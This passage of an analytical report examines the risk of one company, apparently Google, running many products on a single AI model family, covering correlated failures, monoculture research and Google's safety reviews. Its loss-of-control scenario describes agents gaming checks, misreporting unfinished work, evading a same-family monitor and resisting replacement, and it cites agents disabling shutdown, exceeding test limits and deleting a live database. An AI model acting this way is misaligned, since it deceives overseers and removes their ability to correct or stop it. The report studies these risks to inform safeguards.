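Premise 2 also requires a flaw to stay hidden and to affect many products at once, and these requirements are in tension. A flaw that shows up constantly in search, email and coding will not stay hidden for long. Users noticed GPT-4o's flattery within days, for example. A flaw that shows up rarely will tend to do so at different times in different products, unless a common trigger, such as a date, a software update or a piece of text, reaches many products together. Without such a trigger, the flaw's effects have to be hard to see, like a slight bias in medical advice or a weakness in code that no attacker has found yet.

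### Premise 3: checks from the same family miss it

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) examines what happens when models from one family write software, defend it and attack it to find its weak points. Companies have traditionally given these jobs to separate teams so that one team would catch what another missed. Ghanem argues that separate teams, or even separate companies, no longer guarantee independent judgment if they all use the same model.

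The argument can be put in a formula. For a given programming task, let b be the probability that the builder introduces a flaw and t the probability that the tester misses such a flaw. If their errors are unrelated once the task is fixed, then over many tasks:

P(a flaw escapes) = average b × average t + Cov(b, t)

The covariance, Cov(b, t), is positive when tasks that are hard for the builder are also hard for the tester. Suppose that 10% of tasks are hard, and that the builder makes mistakes only in these, in 10% of them, so its average flaw rate is 1%. The tester would miss 55% of flaws in hard tasks and 5% in easy ones, which averages 10%. Multiplying the two averages gives an escape rate of 0.1% of tasks. The true rate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.55, or 0.55%, because every flaw is in a task where the tester is weak.

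A company could measure this effect by comparing how often the tester misses the builder's own flaws with how often it misses flaws somebody else planted. In the example, the rates are 55% and 10%, a ratio of 5.5. A ratio of 1 would mean the two models were independent. The ratio can differ between kinds of flaw, and Ghanem recommends remeasuring it whenever either model changes.

Nobody has yet measured shared failure across all three roles together, so the paper's central claim is a hypothesis. The nearest evidence comes from two 2026 studies that Ghanem cites. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus had five coding agents, running 23 models between them, write 48 versions of one program. Many versions failed in the same places, especially where the specification was hard or ambiguous. Nogueira and colleagues tested twelve models on 224 problems and found that programs from different models failed the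 same tests far more often than they would if their failures were independent.

However, both studies compare builders with other builders, while premise 3 concerns a builder and a checker. Some of the overlap may also have nothing to do with AI, because some problems are hard for everyone. In a 1980s experiment, Knight and Leveson compared 27 programs that people had written independently and found that those also tended to fail on the same inputs. Other research has found that AI judges favour models similar to themselves, which makes a shared blind spot more plausible but does not establish how large it would be in a company's actual review process.

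Google already uses Gemini to write code and to secure it. Google DeepMind (2025) introduced CodeMender, an agent that finds and repairs security flaws, and reported that it had contributed 72 fixes to open-source projects in six months. Google calls the tool "model-agnostic", but it currently runs only on Gemini models, according to The Stack's *Google joins AI vulnerability fight with code fixing agent*.

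Adding safeguards helps less if they share a weakness. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) compares one safeguard that fails 1% of the time with several that each fail 10% of the time. If ten of the weaker safeguards were independent, they would all fail together only once in ten billion cases. But if a tenth of each one's failures come from a cause that defeats all ten (a β of 0.1 in the beta-factor model), they fail together in 1% of cases, which is no better than the single stronger safeguard.

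The best reply to premise 3 is that companies have other kinds of checks. Fuzzers, which feed a program random input until it crashes, don't share a language model's weaknesses, and neither do formal proofs that a program meets its specification. When Google introduced CodeMender, the tool used conventional program analysis as well as Gemini, and people reviewed each patch before submitting it. Ghanem accepts that such tools restore independence for the flaws they cover. But none of them can detect a mistake in the specification. If a company asks for software that deletes old records and defines "old" wrongly, the program can pass every test and still delete the wrong records.

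Human reviewers could catch a shared flaw, but only if they judge the work independently. In a 2023 experiment by Perry and colleagues, people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than people without one and were more likely to believe it was secure. Today's assistants are much better at programming, which may reduce the number of mistakes but also make reviewers even less inclined to look for them.

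### Premise 4: nobody can repair the damage in time

A company that runs a model on its own servers can withdraw it quickly by sending requests to an older version, and users don't have to install anything. OpenAI began to roll back the GPT-4o update three days after release and finished in about a day, even though ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users.

But many products may need the model that the company wants to withdraw. Rijo (2026) reports in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn, Alphabet says* that by October 2026 the Gemini app had more than 1 billion users, and developers were putting nearly 32 billion tokens (pieces of words) a minute through the Gemini API, 40% more than three months earlier. An older version might lack the servers for this traffic or the features that customers' software needs, and it might have the same flaw. The *International AI Safety Report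 2026* notes that fixing problems after deployment disrupts operations and that current measures for fixing them have limited effect.

A model can be hard to withdraw even when its replacement is ready. In August 2025 OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5, then restored GPT-4o for paying users within days because so many people had complained.

The more a shutdown costs, the more evidence a company will want before ordering one. Suppose that a shutdown costs $10 million an hour and that a suspected flaw, if real, does $50 million of harm an hour. Shutting down is worthwhile if the flaw is more than 20% likely to be real. But if four-fifths of the harm falls on people who cannot make the company pay, the company's own loss from the flaw is only $10 million an hour, and it would gain nothing by shutting down even if it were certain the flaw was real. These figures are invented,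 but because other people bear much of the harm from such flaws, a company may wait longer than it should to shut down.

Withdrawing a faulty product does not undo the damage it has already done. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. CrowdStrike withdrew it after 78 minutes, but crashed computers could not download the correction. Technicians had to repair many of them by hand, which took days. AI had no known part in this. But if a model had been writing defective code for months, switching it off would similarly leave that code in place.

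Premise 4 is therefore weak for flaws in a model's live answers and stronger for flaws in code, stored data or messages already sent. The outages of 2025 and 2026 suggest that companies and users can do without Google's AI for several hours, but not whether they could do without it for several weeks. Outages will do more harm as more organisations replace staff or older software with agents.

### Premise 5: the harm is catastrophic

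Very large digital failures have so far fallen well short of catastrophe. Ransomware disabled most of the Irish health service's computer systems in May 2021, and full recovery took about four months. Hospitals cancelled appointments and worked on paper, but the attack did not cause anything like thousands of deaths. To be catastrophic, an AI failure would need to do more than disable one essential service's computers. It might corrupt data that people continued to trust, disrupt several essential services at once, or occur in a system that controls equipment that can kill.

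Equipment that can kill often has protection that does not depend on AI, such as pressure valves and circuit breakers. These protections, like the collision detectors on robots, would not stop an action that is wrong only in context, such as giving a patient a normal dose of the wrong drug.

A flaw in a single product might also be enough to cause a catastrophe. If a jailbreak gave a skilled person substantial help with a biological weapon, it would matter little whether the jailbreak worked in one of Google's products or in ten, though ten would offer more places to try it. Running many products on one model family matters more for accidents, where total harm depends on how many systems fail together.

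### Scenario: a defect in AI-written infrastructure code

Suppose a cloud company has coding agents rewrite the programs that delete expired data, which hundreds of teams maintain separately. In many of these programs, the agents make the same mistake and treat a record with no expiry date as already expired. Months later, an update leaves the expiry date blank across the company's systems.

| Step | Status | Closest evidence |
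|---|---|---|
| Agents repeat one mistake in many programs | Partly observed | Programs from different models fail the same tests |
| AI reviewers and AI-written tests miss it, and engineers approve the code | Conjecture | No study has measured all these roles together |
| The code reaches every region before the faulty part runs | Observed in ordinary software | Google Cloud, June 2025 |
| One data update triggers it worldwide within seconds | Observed in ordinary software | Google Cloud, June 2025 |
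| The programs delete live data | Observed for one customer | UniSuper, May 2024 |
| The same mistake destroys the backups | Conjecture | UniSuper's backups survived |
| Hospitals, banks and utilities lose their records for weeks, and thousands of people die | Conjecture | None |

UniSuper is an Australian pension fund with more than 600,000 members. Google's staff left one setting blank when they created the fund's private cloud, so Google's systems automatically deleted the cloud a year later. UniSuper was offline for about a week and recovered because it had backups outside the deleted system.

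The later technical steps therefore have precedents, but those precedents do not depend on AI. Google has not said that AI wrote the faulty code in its June 2025 outage. In this scenario, AI repeats the same mistake in many places. Human programmers often put code they need more than once in a shared library, where one correction repairs every program that uses it. Agents can easily write the code afresh for each team, and engineers would then have hundreds of copies to find. Agents could also speed up the search if they recognised the mistake once someone had pointed it out.

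The easiest way to stop this scenario is to protect the backups. A company can keep copies that its ordinary software has no permission to delete, or make every deletion reversible for 30 days. Neither requires anyone to foresee the particular mistake. Ghanem treats reversibility as the most important criterion for deciding what AI may do unsupervised, and gives the example of an agent that deleted a company's live database in 2025 despite an instruction to change nothing. The company recovered the data from a snapshot that was outside the agent's control.

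### Scenario: agents in several products with the same misaligned goal

A misaligned goal is one that a model pursues although its developers did not intend it. This scenario starts with a fairly ordinary example.

1. Reinforcement learning rewards agents when an automatic check passes, and the model learns to satisfy the check even if the work is bad. Testers have observed behavior of this kind, as in Gray Swan's tests of Gemini 4 Neon.
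2. Several products adopt the same version, and customers give its agents permission to act. Companies already do this, as Google does with Neon.
3. Agents in different products cheat in similar ways. A coding agent removes a failing test, an agent that runs servers silences an alarm, and an office assistant reports unfinished work as complete. There are examples of individual agents cheating in tests, but no published case of one tendency causing trouble across a company's products at the same time.
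4. A monitoring agent from the same family accepts the false reports. This is conjecture as far as real products are concerned.
5. Engineers notice and try to replace the model, and the agents resist because replacement would interfere with their goal. Palisade Research reported in 2025 that OpenAI's o3 sometimes disabled a shutdown mechanism in experiments. Sustained resistance by agents across several products is conjecture.
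6. People lose control of essential systems for long enough to cause a catastrophe. This too is conjecture.

*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) provides some support for the middle of this sequence. It describes "monoculture collapse", in which agents built on similar models fail on the same inputs, and "conformity bias", in which agents reinforce one another's errors instead of checking them. A group of agents can therefore be unsafe even if each passed its own safety test. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) adds that agents built on similar models may share security weaknesses. The misaligned goal could then come from an attacker instead of from training.

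Neither mechanism requires a common plan, and the move from similar misbehavior to a common plan is the weakest part of the scenario. Two agents can each have the goal of making their own work look finished and still conflict. A coding agent's goal is to get its change accepted, while a reviewing agent trained to find faults may do better by rejecting it, so the two could end up exposing each other. Agents in search, coding and robotics would need a goal about the world outside their own tasks to work towards one result, such as preventing the company from replacing their model. They would also need to coordinate, or be similar enough to choose compatible actions without communicating.

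Google does not believe that its agents are at this stage. According to Axios' *Google DeepMind prepares for rogue AI agents* (2026), most of the incidents flagged by Google's monitoring involved misunderstood instructions or overeager agents, and the company thinks truly dangerous autonomous agents are still to come. Google is judging its own products, but its view fits the public record. The incidents are also a reason to take the early steps seriously, because an overeager agent with broad permissions can do damage without any hidden plan.

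### How close any incident has come

No known AI incident has come near catastrophe as defined here. The Gemini agents that broke into three companies during a test came closest to the loss-of-control scenario, because they acted outside the limits their testers had intended. But they were trying to complete an exercise, and there is no public evidence that they resisted being stopped or caused lasting harm. The worst harms people attribute to chatbots are individual deaths. Several families have sued OpenAI over suicides that followed long conversations with ChatGPT. If their claims are right, a flaw in a widely used model contributed to deaths before the company corrected it, though on a far smaller scale than a catastrophe.

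Google Cloud's outage of June 2025 came closest to matching the technical part of the argument, because a staged rollout failed to catch the flaw, which then hit every region at once. But the outage ended within hours in most places because the off switch for the faulty code still worked.

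## Whether using several different models would be safer

A company could try to keep one flaw from reaching every product by running different models in different products. This protects users only if the models fail on different occasions, and is worth doing only if the alternatives are not much worse than the model they replace. Computer scientists and philosophers have debated similar choices using the term "monoculture", which means that many systems or decision-makers rely on the same model or component.

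### The case against monoculture

The word "monoculture" comes from farming, where one disease can ruin every field planted with the same crop. In September 2003, a few weeks after the Blaster worm spread through Windows computers, Dan Geer and six other security specialists applied the idea to software. Most computers ran Microsoft's operating system, so an attack that worked on one would work on most of the others. The specialists concluded that Microsoft's dominance was itself a security risk and that governments should encourage competing systems.

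Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, were concerned with the people whom algorithms judge. If many employers screen applications with the same software, or with programs trained on the same data, all of them may reject the same applicant. The paper calls this outcome homogenisation and measures it as a ratio:

H = (share of people whom every system fails) ÷ (product of the systems' failure rates)

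Suppose three employers each wrongly reject 20% of applicants. If their mistakes were independent, all three would wrongly reject 0.8% of applicants (0.2³). If the actual figure is 4%, then H, the ratio of the actual rate to the rate expected under independence, is 5.

In tests on standard fairness datasets, sharing training data reliably raised H. Sharing a general-purpose model had mixed effects, which surprised the researchers. For both an image model and a language model, H was higher when they trained only a small final layer for each task than when they fine-tuned the whole model. Two products built on one model may therefore share more or fewer failures depending on how their teams adapt it.

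Geer's argument is about rare disasters, and Bommasani's is about unlucky individuals. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) argue that a shared algorithm can make decisions worse on average, even without a disaster and even if it is more accurate than the methods it replaces.

### How a more accurate algorithm can lead to worse hiring

In their model, two firms each hire one person. They choose in random order, and each takes the highest candidate on its list who is still available. A firm can use its own recruiter's list or buy one from an algorithm that gives every customer the same list. All the lists contain random errors. In one version, the Mallows model, the probability of a particular ranking is:

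P(ranking) = φ⁻ᵈ ÷ Z

Here d is the number of pairs of candidates in the wrong order, φ (phi) is the accuracy of the method, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. If φ is 2, each extra pair in the wrong order halves the probability.

Suppose there are three candidates, worth 100, 50 and 0 to whichever firm hires them. Each recruiter has a φ of 2 and puts the best candidate first 57.1% of the time. The algorithm has a φ of 2.2 and does so 60.2% of the time. The model then gives these average values for a firm's hire:

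| | Other firm uses its recruiter | Other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its recruiter | 62.07 | 61.35 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 64.08 | 61.94 |

Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever the other firm does, so both adopt it. They end up with 61.94 each, slightly less than the 62.07 they would have had if both had used their own recruiters. The loss comes from candidates both firms overlook. When the algorithm ranks the best candidate last, which happens 12.4% of the time, neither firm hires her. Each recruiter is less accurate than the algorithm, but the second can notice someone the first missed, so the best candidate goes unhired only 11.6% of the time.

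Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that under the Mallows model, some algorithm with this effect exists for any level of recruiter accuracy. But the effect can be small and limited to a narrow range. In this example the loss is 0.2%, and it occurs only if the algorithm's φ is between about 2.14 and 2.22. Above that range, sharing the algorithm is better for everyone. Kleinberg and Raghavan's own examples include a loss of about 4% with two firms and a fall from 0.552 to 0.551 with three, although they can also construct cases in which a gain turns into a loss. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) derives a tight limit on the damage in such hiring markets and concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare there.

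### Hedden and Raghavan's reply

Raghavan has since co-written a defence of monoculture, *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026), which responds to the main objections one by one.

The best-known worry is exclusion, where someone rejected by one firm is rejected by all. They answer that this doesn't follow even if every firm ranks the candidates the same way, because once the first firm hires its top choice, the runner-up is at the top of the next firm's list. If the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people go without one either way. With three candidates, two jobs and no information about the rankings, each candidate has a one-in-three chance of missing out, whether the two firms share a ranking or use different ones.

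A single biased hiring algorithm might shut out a whole social group, and ninety algorithms are unlikely to share the same bias. But a group can also miss out when no algorithm ranks it last. If each firm has one job and a different favorite, a candidate whom every firm ranks second gets nothing. Which arrangement excludes groups more often depends on the algorithms' biases, and investigators may find bias more easily when there is only one algorithm. A single algorithm also wouldn't necessarily leave the same people jobless every year, since a decent one changes its rankings as candidates gain experience.

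Another objection is that using one algorithm reduces people's agency, or their power to improve their own prospects. A rejected applicant may have no second system to try, and everyone has a reason to learn to game the same test. Hedden and Raghavan reply that a shared algorithm can still reward new skills. Having many systems favors people who can send many applications, and applicants can still game the system of whichever firm they choose.

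Hedden and Raghavan take the loss of information more seriously. Several separate judgments contain more information than one, as the hiring example shows, but one system can combine them. In simulations with 1,000 candidates, an ensemble that averaged the firms' separate estimates hired the best people, separate algorithms came close behind, and an ordinary shared algorithm did worst. Shared systems may also explore too little. If early bad luck makes a good option look poor, a shared system may never try it again, while one of several separate systems might still discover it. Hedden and Raghavan call this perhaps the most compelling objection, though they note that large platforms deliberately try uncertain options. They also admit that ensembles may be impractical, because someone still has to produce all the separate judgments.

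### When the decision-makers belong to one company

A parent company that owned both firms in the hiring example would care about their combined result. The two hires are worth about 123.9 in total if both firms use the algorithm and 124.1 if both use recruiters, but 125.4 if one uses the algorithm and the other a recruiter. Neither manager would volunteer to keep the recruiter, because that firm gets only 61.35, but the parent could order one to do so and make up the difference. A company with many products can similarly choose a mix of models that competing firms would not reach on their own.

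Hedden and Raghavan expect competition to limit monoculture, because a firm can profit from information its rivals lack. Divisions of one company have less reason to compete in this way, and a central budget pushes them towards sharing. The company already has all its divisions' data, though, so an ensemble is easier to build. Every product would then depend on the ensemble, and an outage in the software that combines the models' answers could stop them all.

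The reply about exclusion works less well inside a company, because it depends on a fixed number of places. There is no fixed number of accounts that a company can suspend or wrong medical answers that it can give. In 2022 the *New York Times* reported that Google had closed a father's account after its systems flagged photos he had taken of his son for a doctor. He lost his email, phone service and stored photos, and nobody else gained an account as a result. A single decision caused all these losses, but several divisions making separate decisions about users could produce a similar result if they used the same model. Hedden and Raghavan accept that their argument does not cover such cases. Their example is film awards, where every jury could choose the same actor.

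Even a company that can require its products to use different models may choose less variety than would be best for society, because customers bear much of the harm when all its products fail at once.

### Separately written programs often fail together

The case for using several models assumes that they make different mistakes. Software engineers once hoped to get this benefit from N-version programming, in which separate teams write their own versions of a program, and a computer runs them all and uses the majority answer. Knight and Leveson tested this in an experiment published in 1986, using 27 programs that each had to decide from radar readings whether to launch an interceptor missile. After passing 200 trial cases, the programs ran on a million random ones. They failed on the same cases far more often than independent programs would have, because their programmers had made similar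 mistakes in the same difficult pieces of geometry.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with the original specification. It tried 69 combinations of coding agent, model and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the 200 trial cases. In the million-case test, two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected from their individual failure rates. Many made the same mistake of computing the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that encloses them, which is sometimes smaller. Switching languages often did not help, as 81 of the 146 pairs of faulty programs in different languages failed on exactly the same inputs.

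Voting still reduced failures, from 387 of the million inputs for the average program to 131 for the average group of three. But one very bad program accounts for more than half of the 387, and any two better programs could outvote it. If the programs had failed independently at the same individual rates, the average group of three would have failed on only about 0.3 inputs. Of the 17,296 possible groups, 11,844 made no mistakes, but 10,296 of those had at least two flawless members, which was enough to win every vote. Voting removed every failure in 1,548 of the other 7,000 groups. Diversity therefore protected well against a single bad program but did little to prevent failures when several programs made the same mistake.

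The missile program is only one task. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) covered 224 programming problems. On average, a single program had an 88% chance of passing every test, compared with 90% for three programs voting and 91% for five. The groups of three achieved 43% of the improvement they would have if their programs had failed independently. The table shows how this share depended on what the three programs had in common.

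| Feature | Same for all three programs | At least two different kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 27% | 44% |
| Programming language | 37% | 44% |
| Style of prompt | 41% | 44% |

Using another model helped most, and rewording the request did almost nothing. The choice of models also mattered. The pair whose failures overlapped least, OpenAI's GPT-OSS and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, achieved 59% of the possible gain in groups of three. But the most reliable pair, GPT-OSS and GPT-4.1-mini, scored 97%, while GPT-OSS alone scored 98%, so a company that already had GPT-OSS would have gained nothing by adding the weaker GPT-4.1-mini. Failures also overlapped more on extreme inputs, such as the largest permitted numbers, where a backup would be most useful.

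Even programs that failed on different inputs often had the same underlying fault. On one problem, 34 faulty programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most contained the same reasoning error. They used totals for the whole grid when the answer depended on where the values were.

### Models from different companies also share errors

Different models also often give the same wrong answers to general questions. Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 language models in 2025 and found that, on one public leaderboard, two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models choosing at random among three wrong options would agree a third of the time. Models with the same developer or architecture had more errors in common, but the more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when their developers and architectures differed.

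Shashwat Goel and colleagues reported in the same year that models' mistakes were becoming more similar as the models became more capable. They also found that AI judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after allowing for those models' accuracy. This is a particular problem for a company that uses one model to grade another from the same family. A judge from a different family may be less biased, but the advantage shrinks if all the best models start to make the same mistakes.

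*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. Averaging three forecasts with equally variable errors and that correlation removes only about 15% of the error variance, compared with two-thirds if the errors are independent. But part of the correlation comes from measuring error as the forecast minus the outcome. When an unlikely event happens, every forecaster who thought it unlikely is wrong in the same direction. The models tested are also now old.

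Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, tested whether a shared developer or shared ability made models behave alike. They gave seven models 64 trading scenarios, removed each model's ordinary reaction to the gap between a share's price and its true value, and compared the remaining behaviour across all 21 pairs of models. More capable pairs behaved more alike. Sharing a developer made no statistically significant difference, although with only seven models the study could easily have missed a modest effect.

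Their formula shows how correlation limits the benefit of adding more models. If N models each have variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ, then:

Variance of their average = (1 − ρ)σ² ÷ N + ρσ²

Adding models shrinks the first term towards zero but leaves the second unchanged. In the trading data, a single model had a variance of 0.021, and no number of similar models could bring the variance of their average below 0.010.

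Correlated behavior was not always harmful. In simulated markets with accurate information, AI traders kept prices closer to true values than random traders did, and more AI traders meant smaller errors. The result reversed when every trader received commentary claiming that the stated value was 25–30% too high. In markets made up only of AI traders, the average price error rose to five to seven times the baseline. But each market contained only one AI model, so the experiment doesn't show whether a mixture would have done better. Several different models might all have been misled by the same false commentary, just as several assistants might all follow instructions in the same malicious email.

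Nogueira's results seem to conflict with these findings, because the stronger models in that study failed in more distinctive ways. The tasks may explain the difference. In programming, weak models often shared crude faults that the strongest avoided, such as using methods too slow for large inputs. On one problem, four models produced 209 of the 254 programs with a timeout fault. On multiple-choice tests, strong models may fail mainly on questions with a tempting wrong answer. As models improve, they may therefore become more alike in some kinds of work and less alike in others.

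### Excess agreement depends on the baseline

Two models can also succeed and fail together because some questions are harder than others. If each model is right 90% of the time and their mistakes are independent, both will succeed or both will fail in 82% of cases (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). But if both always answer the easiest 80% of questions correctly, and each has an independent 50% chance on the rest, their results will match in 90% of cases and they will fail together in 5%, not 1%, even though each is still right 90% of the time. Someone who ignored the difficulty of the questions would wrongly infer that the models influence or resemble each other.

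Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalysed two datasets that Kim had used. When they allowed for some questions being harder than others, the apparent excess agreement fell sharply and in some cases became slightly negative. But this correction can hide real similarity. Researchers have to estimate difficulty from the models' own answers, so a question that all the models get wrong because of a shared blind spot looks hard. When Jo and colleagues analysed OpenAI's models alone, the models appeared almost unrelated, and their similarity showed only when other companies' models were added for comparison. They also prove that a flexible enough baseline can account for any pattern of agreement.

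A company that tests only its own model family could easily make this mistake. If every Gemini version missed the same security hole, Google's testers might conclude that the hole was hard to find, even though a rival's model would have found it at once. Outside models are therefore useful in testing even if no product runs on them.

It makes little difference to users whether two models fail together because of similar training or because the question is hard. In the example above, both fail in 5% of cases either way. The cause matters to the company because the remedies differ. Buying another model may help if the failures come from a gap in training, but if every model gets the question wrong, the company needs a different kind of check or a clearer specification.

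### What diversity costs

The most obvious drawback of adding a second model is that the products using it will be worse if it is weaker than the first. Suppose ten products run on model A, and a serious flaw disables all ten in 0.1% of years. The company moves five of them to model B, which is three times as likely to have such a flaw. If the two models' flaws are independent, a flaw now disables five products in about 0.4% of years, so the move reduces expected harm only if ten simultaneous failures do more than about four times as much harm as five. If half of A's flaws also affect B, ten failures must do more than six times as much harm as five. These figures are invented, but they show why a second model can be sensible for hospital records, where simultaneous failures may do disproportionate harm, but wasteful for photo captions.

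Each added model also needs its own safety tests. If a flaw appears in one of every 1,000 test conversations, 3,000 conversations have a 95% chance of exposing it. If the company splits those 3,000 conversations evenly between two models, the chance of exposing such a flaw in a given model falls to about 78%. When researchers report a new attack, the company has to investigate it on both models, and retraining one does not fix the other.

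Using different models can also help an attacker. If fooling any one assistant gives access to a user's whole account, each additional model gives the attacker another chance. Ten different assistants with the same permissions could therefore be less safe than ten copies of the best one. A second model protects users when an attack has to fool both, for instance when one writes a program and the other must approve it. Companies therefore have more reason to use different models to check one another than to use different models across products.

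### Which differences help most

*Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) examines when a company can avoid one model's errors by training another on the same data, for programs that sort cases into two classes. Some errors come from chance in training, such as the order of the examples, and retraining with a different random start may avoid them. Other errors come from gaps in the data. If a dataset contains no patients with a rare condition, every model trained on it may fail those patients. Fresh data can help. If a model trained on one sample has a 10% chance of failing a particular patient, three models trained on separate samples of the same size all fail that patient only 0.1% of the time. But this takes three times as much data, and the paper proves that some gaps can't be overcome without substantially more data.

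Separate training data is hard to find for large language models because most developers train on much of the same public internet. Ghanem argues that a model from another supplier has different later training and usually different weights, but typically shares much of the same data. If the company reuses the old system prompt, search sources and agent software, any faults in those carry over too. Changing the tools along with the model may therefore protect a company more than changing the model alone.

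Fuzzers and formal proofs differ most from a language model, but they cannot correct a bad specification, which takes someone who knows what the program is for. In the missile experiment, some failures came from an ambiguous rule for comparing angles, and a clearer rule would have prevented them in every version.

A company can also keep a different model on standby in case it has to withdraw the main one. It would accept weaker answers only during an emergency, so the overall loss in quality would be small. But it would have to keep enough servers available and regularly send the standby some real requests, because a model that has never handled the products' tools and traffic might fail when needed.

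## What counts as a release and who reviews it

A company has to decide when each of its models is safe enough to release. Google splits this decision between a model review, which determines whether it may release a model, and a product review, which determines whether it may launch a product built on that model. One model can go into dozens of products, so Google could test it thoroughly once and never test it again in the settings where most people use it. Whether Google's rules prevent this depends on how they define a new model or a new deployment.

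### Google's two reviews

Google's *Progress Report* (2026), a February account of its work on responsible AI, describes reviews of both models and applications. Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum approves model releases. Applications go through the company's "launch infrastructure", risk reviews by central experts, and other forums that focus on applications. The one-paragraph description does not cover how often the forums reject a launch, or whether a product reviewer who finds a fault in a model can send the model back.

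Model reviews and product reviews are suited to catching different flaws. Model reviewers can check whether the weights contain dangerous knowledge and whether post-training has made the model refuse to share it. Product reviewers know which tools the model will have and who will use it. It is less clear which review should catch a danger that arises between products. In the calendar attack on Gemini, the calendar and the home controls each worked as designed, so someone who reviewed either alone might have seen nothing wrong.

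The reviews cannot always run one after the other. Gemini 4 Hydrogen went into Search on the day of its release, so if Google followed its usual process, the search team began its review before then, perhaps on an unfinished version.

The table below uses Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, to show where decisions are made. The first three rows come from Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025). The rest are inferred from the general procedure, because there is no public record of what either set of reviewers discussed.

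| Decision | Outcome for Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|
| Does the finished version need the full tests again? | No. Google had run its weapons tests on a similar earlier version and ran only a limited set on the final one |
| Has the model reached a critical level of dangerous ability? | No, though it passed an early-warning mark for cyberattacks |
| Is the remaining risk acceptable? | Yes, because it had reached no critical level |
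| May Google release the model? | Yes. The Launch Review forum makes this decision |
| May Chrome use Gemini 3 to operate websites for people? | Yes, with extra safeguards. Product reviewers make this decision |
| Does a later version need a full assessment? | Only if it is more capable in ways that matter |

Outside testers also worked on the earlier version, and Google relied on their results because its general tests found no material change in capability after that version. This is reasonable for knowledge of chemistry, which late adjustments rarely increase much, but less so for refusals and other behaviors, which the last rounds of post-training can change without making the model more capable.

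### What Google counts as a model and a deployment

The rules for the most serious risks are in Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, dated 17 April. Google DeepMind still listed it as the latest version in late July.

Google defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model whose abilities approach or exceed those of its other models. It treats two versions as the same model if their basic abilities come mainly from the same "foundational training run". If an image generator, a voice model and a chatbot all build on Gemini 3 Pro's pretraining, they may therefore be versions of one model, even if customers know them by different names. Distillation makes the boundary less clear, because a student model has its own training run and the definition does not mention this case.

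Google's definition of deployment depends on who receives the model.

| Type | Who can use the model | What Google requires |
|---|---|---|
| External deployment | Anyone outside Google | A full assessment before the first one for a new frontier model |
| Low-risk external deployment | Particular outside groups, in a small private release | Google may skip the full assessment if its reviewers accept the remaining risk |
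| Internal deployment | Google's employees | No review of safeguards against misuse |
| High-risk internal deployment | Employees, for work that could enable a severe threat | A review of the remaining risk, once the model reaches a threshold for misalignment or AI research |

Google's examples of high-risk internal work are building security infrastructure and automating AI research. The agents that choose and run experiments for the next Gemini appear to fit the second category. But the framework requires approval for that use only if the model has reached one of the relevant thresholds. Google considers background checks and access restrictions enough to deal with employees who might misuse a model to help build weapons or attack computers.

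### The thresholds

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability that triggers extra safeguards. Google calls its thresholds for severe harm Critical Capability Levels. In April 2026 it added Tracked Capability Levels for abilities that could cause significant but not severe harm.

| Risk | Tracked level | Critical level |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Helps people with low to medium resources enough to create a material risk of attacks causing significant harm | Helps the same people enough to add expected harm on a severe scale |
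| Cyberattacks | None | Helps enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale |
| Harmful manipulation | None | Can systematically change people's beliefs and behavior in high-stakes settings, adding expected harm on a severe scale |
| Misalignment | Understands its situation and evades basic oversight well enough that Google can't rule out its significantly undermining human control | Google uses the levels for AI research |
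| AI research | None | Has substantially accelerated AI progress, or can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI at about the same cost |

For each critical level, Google recommends a degree of security for the weights, on a scale from the research institute RAND. Anyone who stole the weights could remove the safeguards, so abilities that would be worth more to a powerful thief call for more security. Google recommends "2+" for the weapons, cyberattack and manipulation levels, 3 for accelerating AI research, and 4 for automating it.

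None of these thresholds depends on how many products use a model. They also don't cover most accidents, such as the data-deletion scenario described earlier, which ordinary code and product review would mostly handle. Google has other safety practices for risks outside the framework, but its detailed procedure with defined triggers covers only the risks in the table.

### The five steps

The framework's risk process has five steps: risk identification, inherent risk assessment, mitigation, residual risk assessment and a decision on whether the risk is acceptable.

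Google identifies risks by working out how a model might contribute to severe harm. For its cyber work on Gemini 3 Pro, it studied more than ten of the most damaging attacks of the previous 15 years. Experts estimated what each phase had cost the attackers and how much of that work AI might do. For example, if reconnaissance accounted for $200,000 of a $1 million attack and a model could do three-quarters of it at almost no cost, the attack would cost about $150,000 less. Google used estimates of this kind to interpret its test results.

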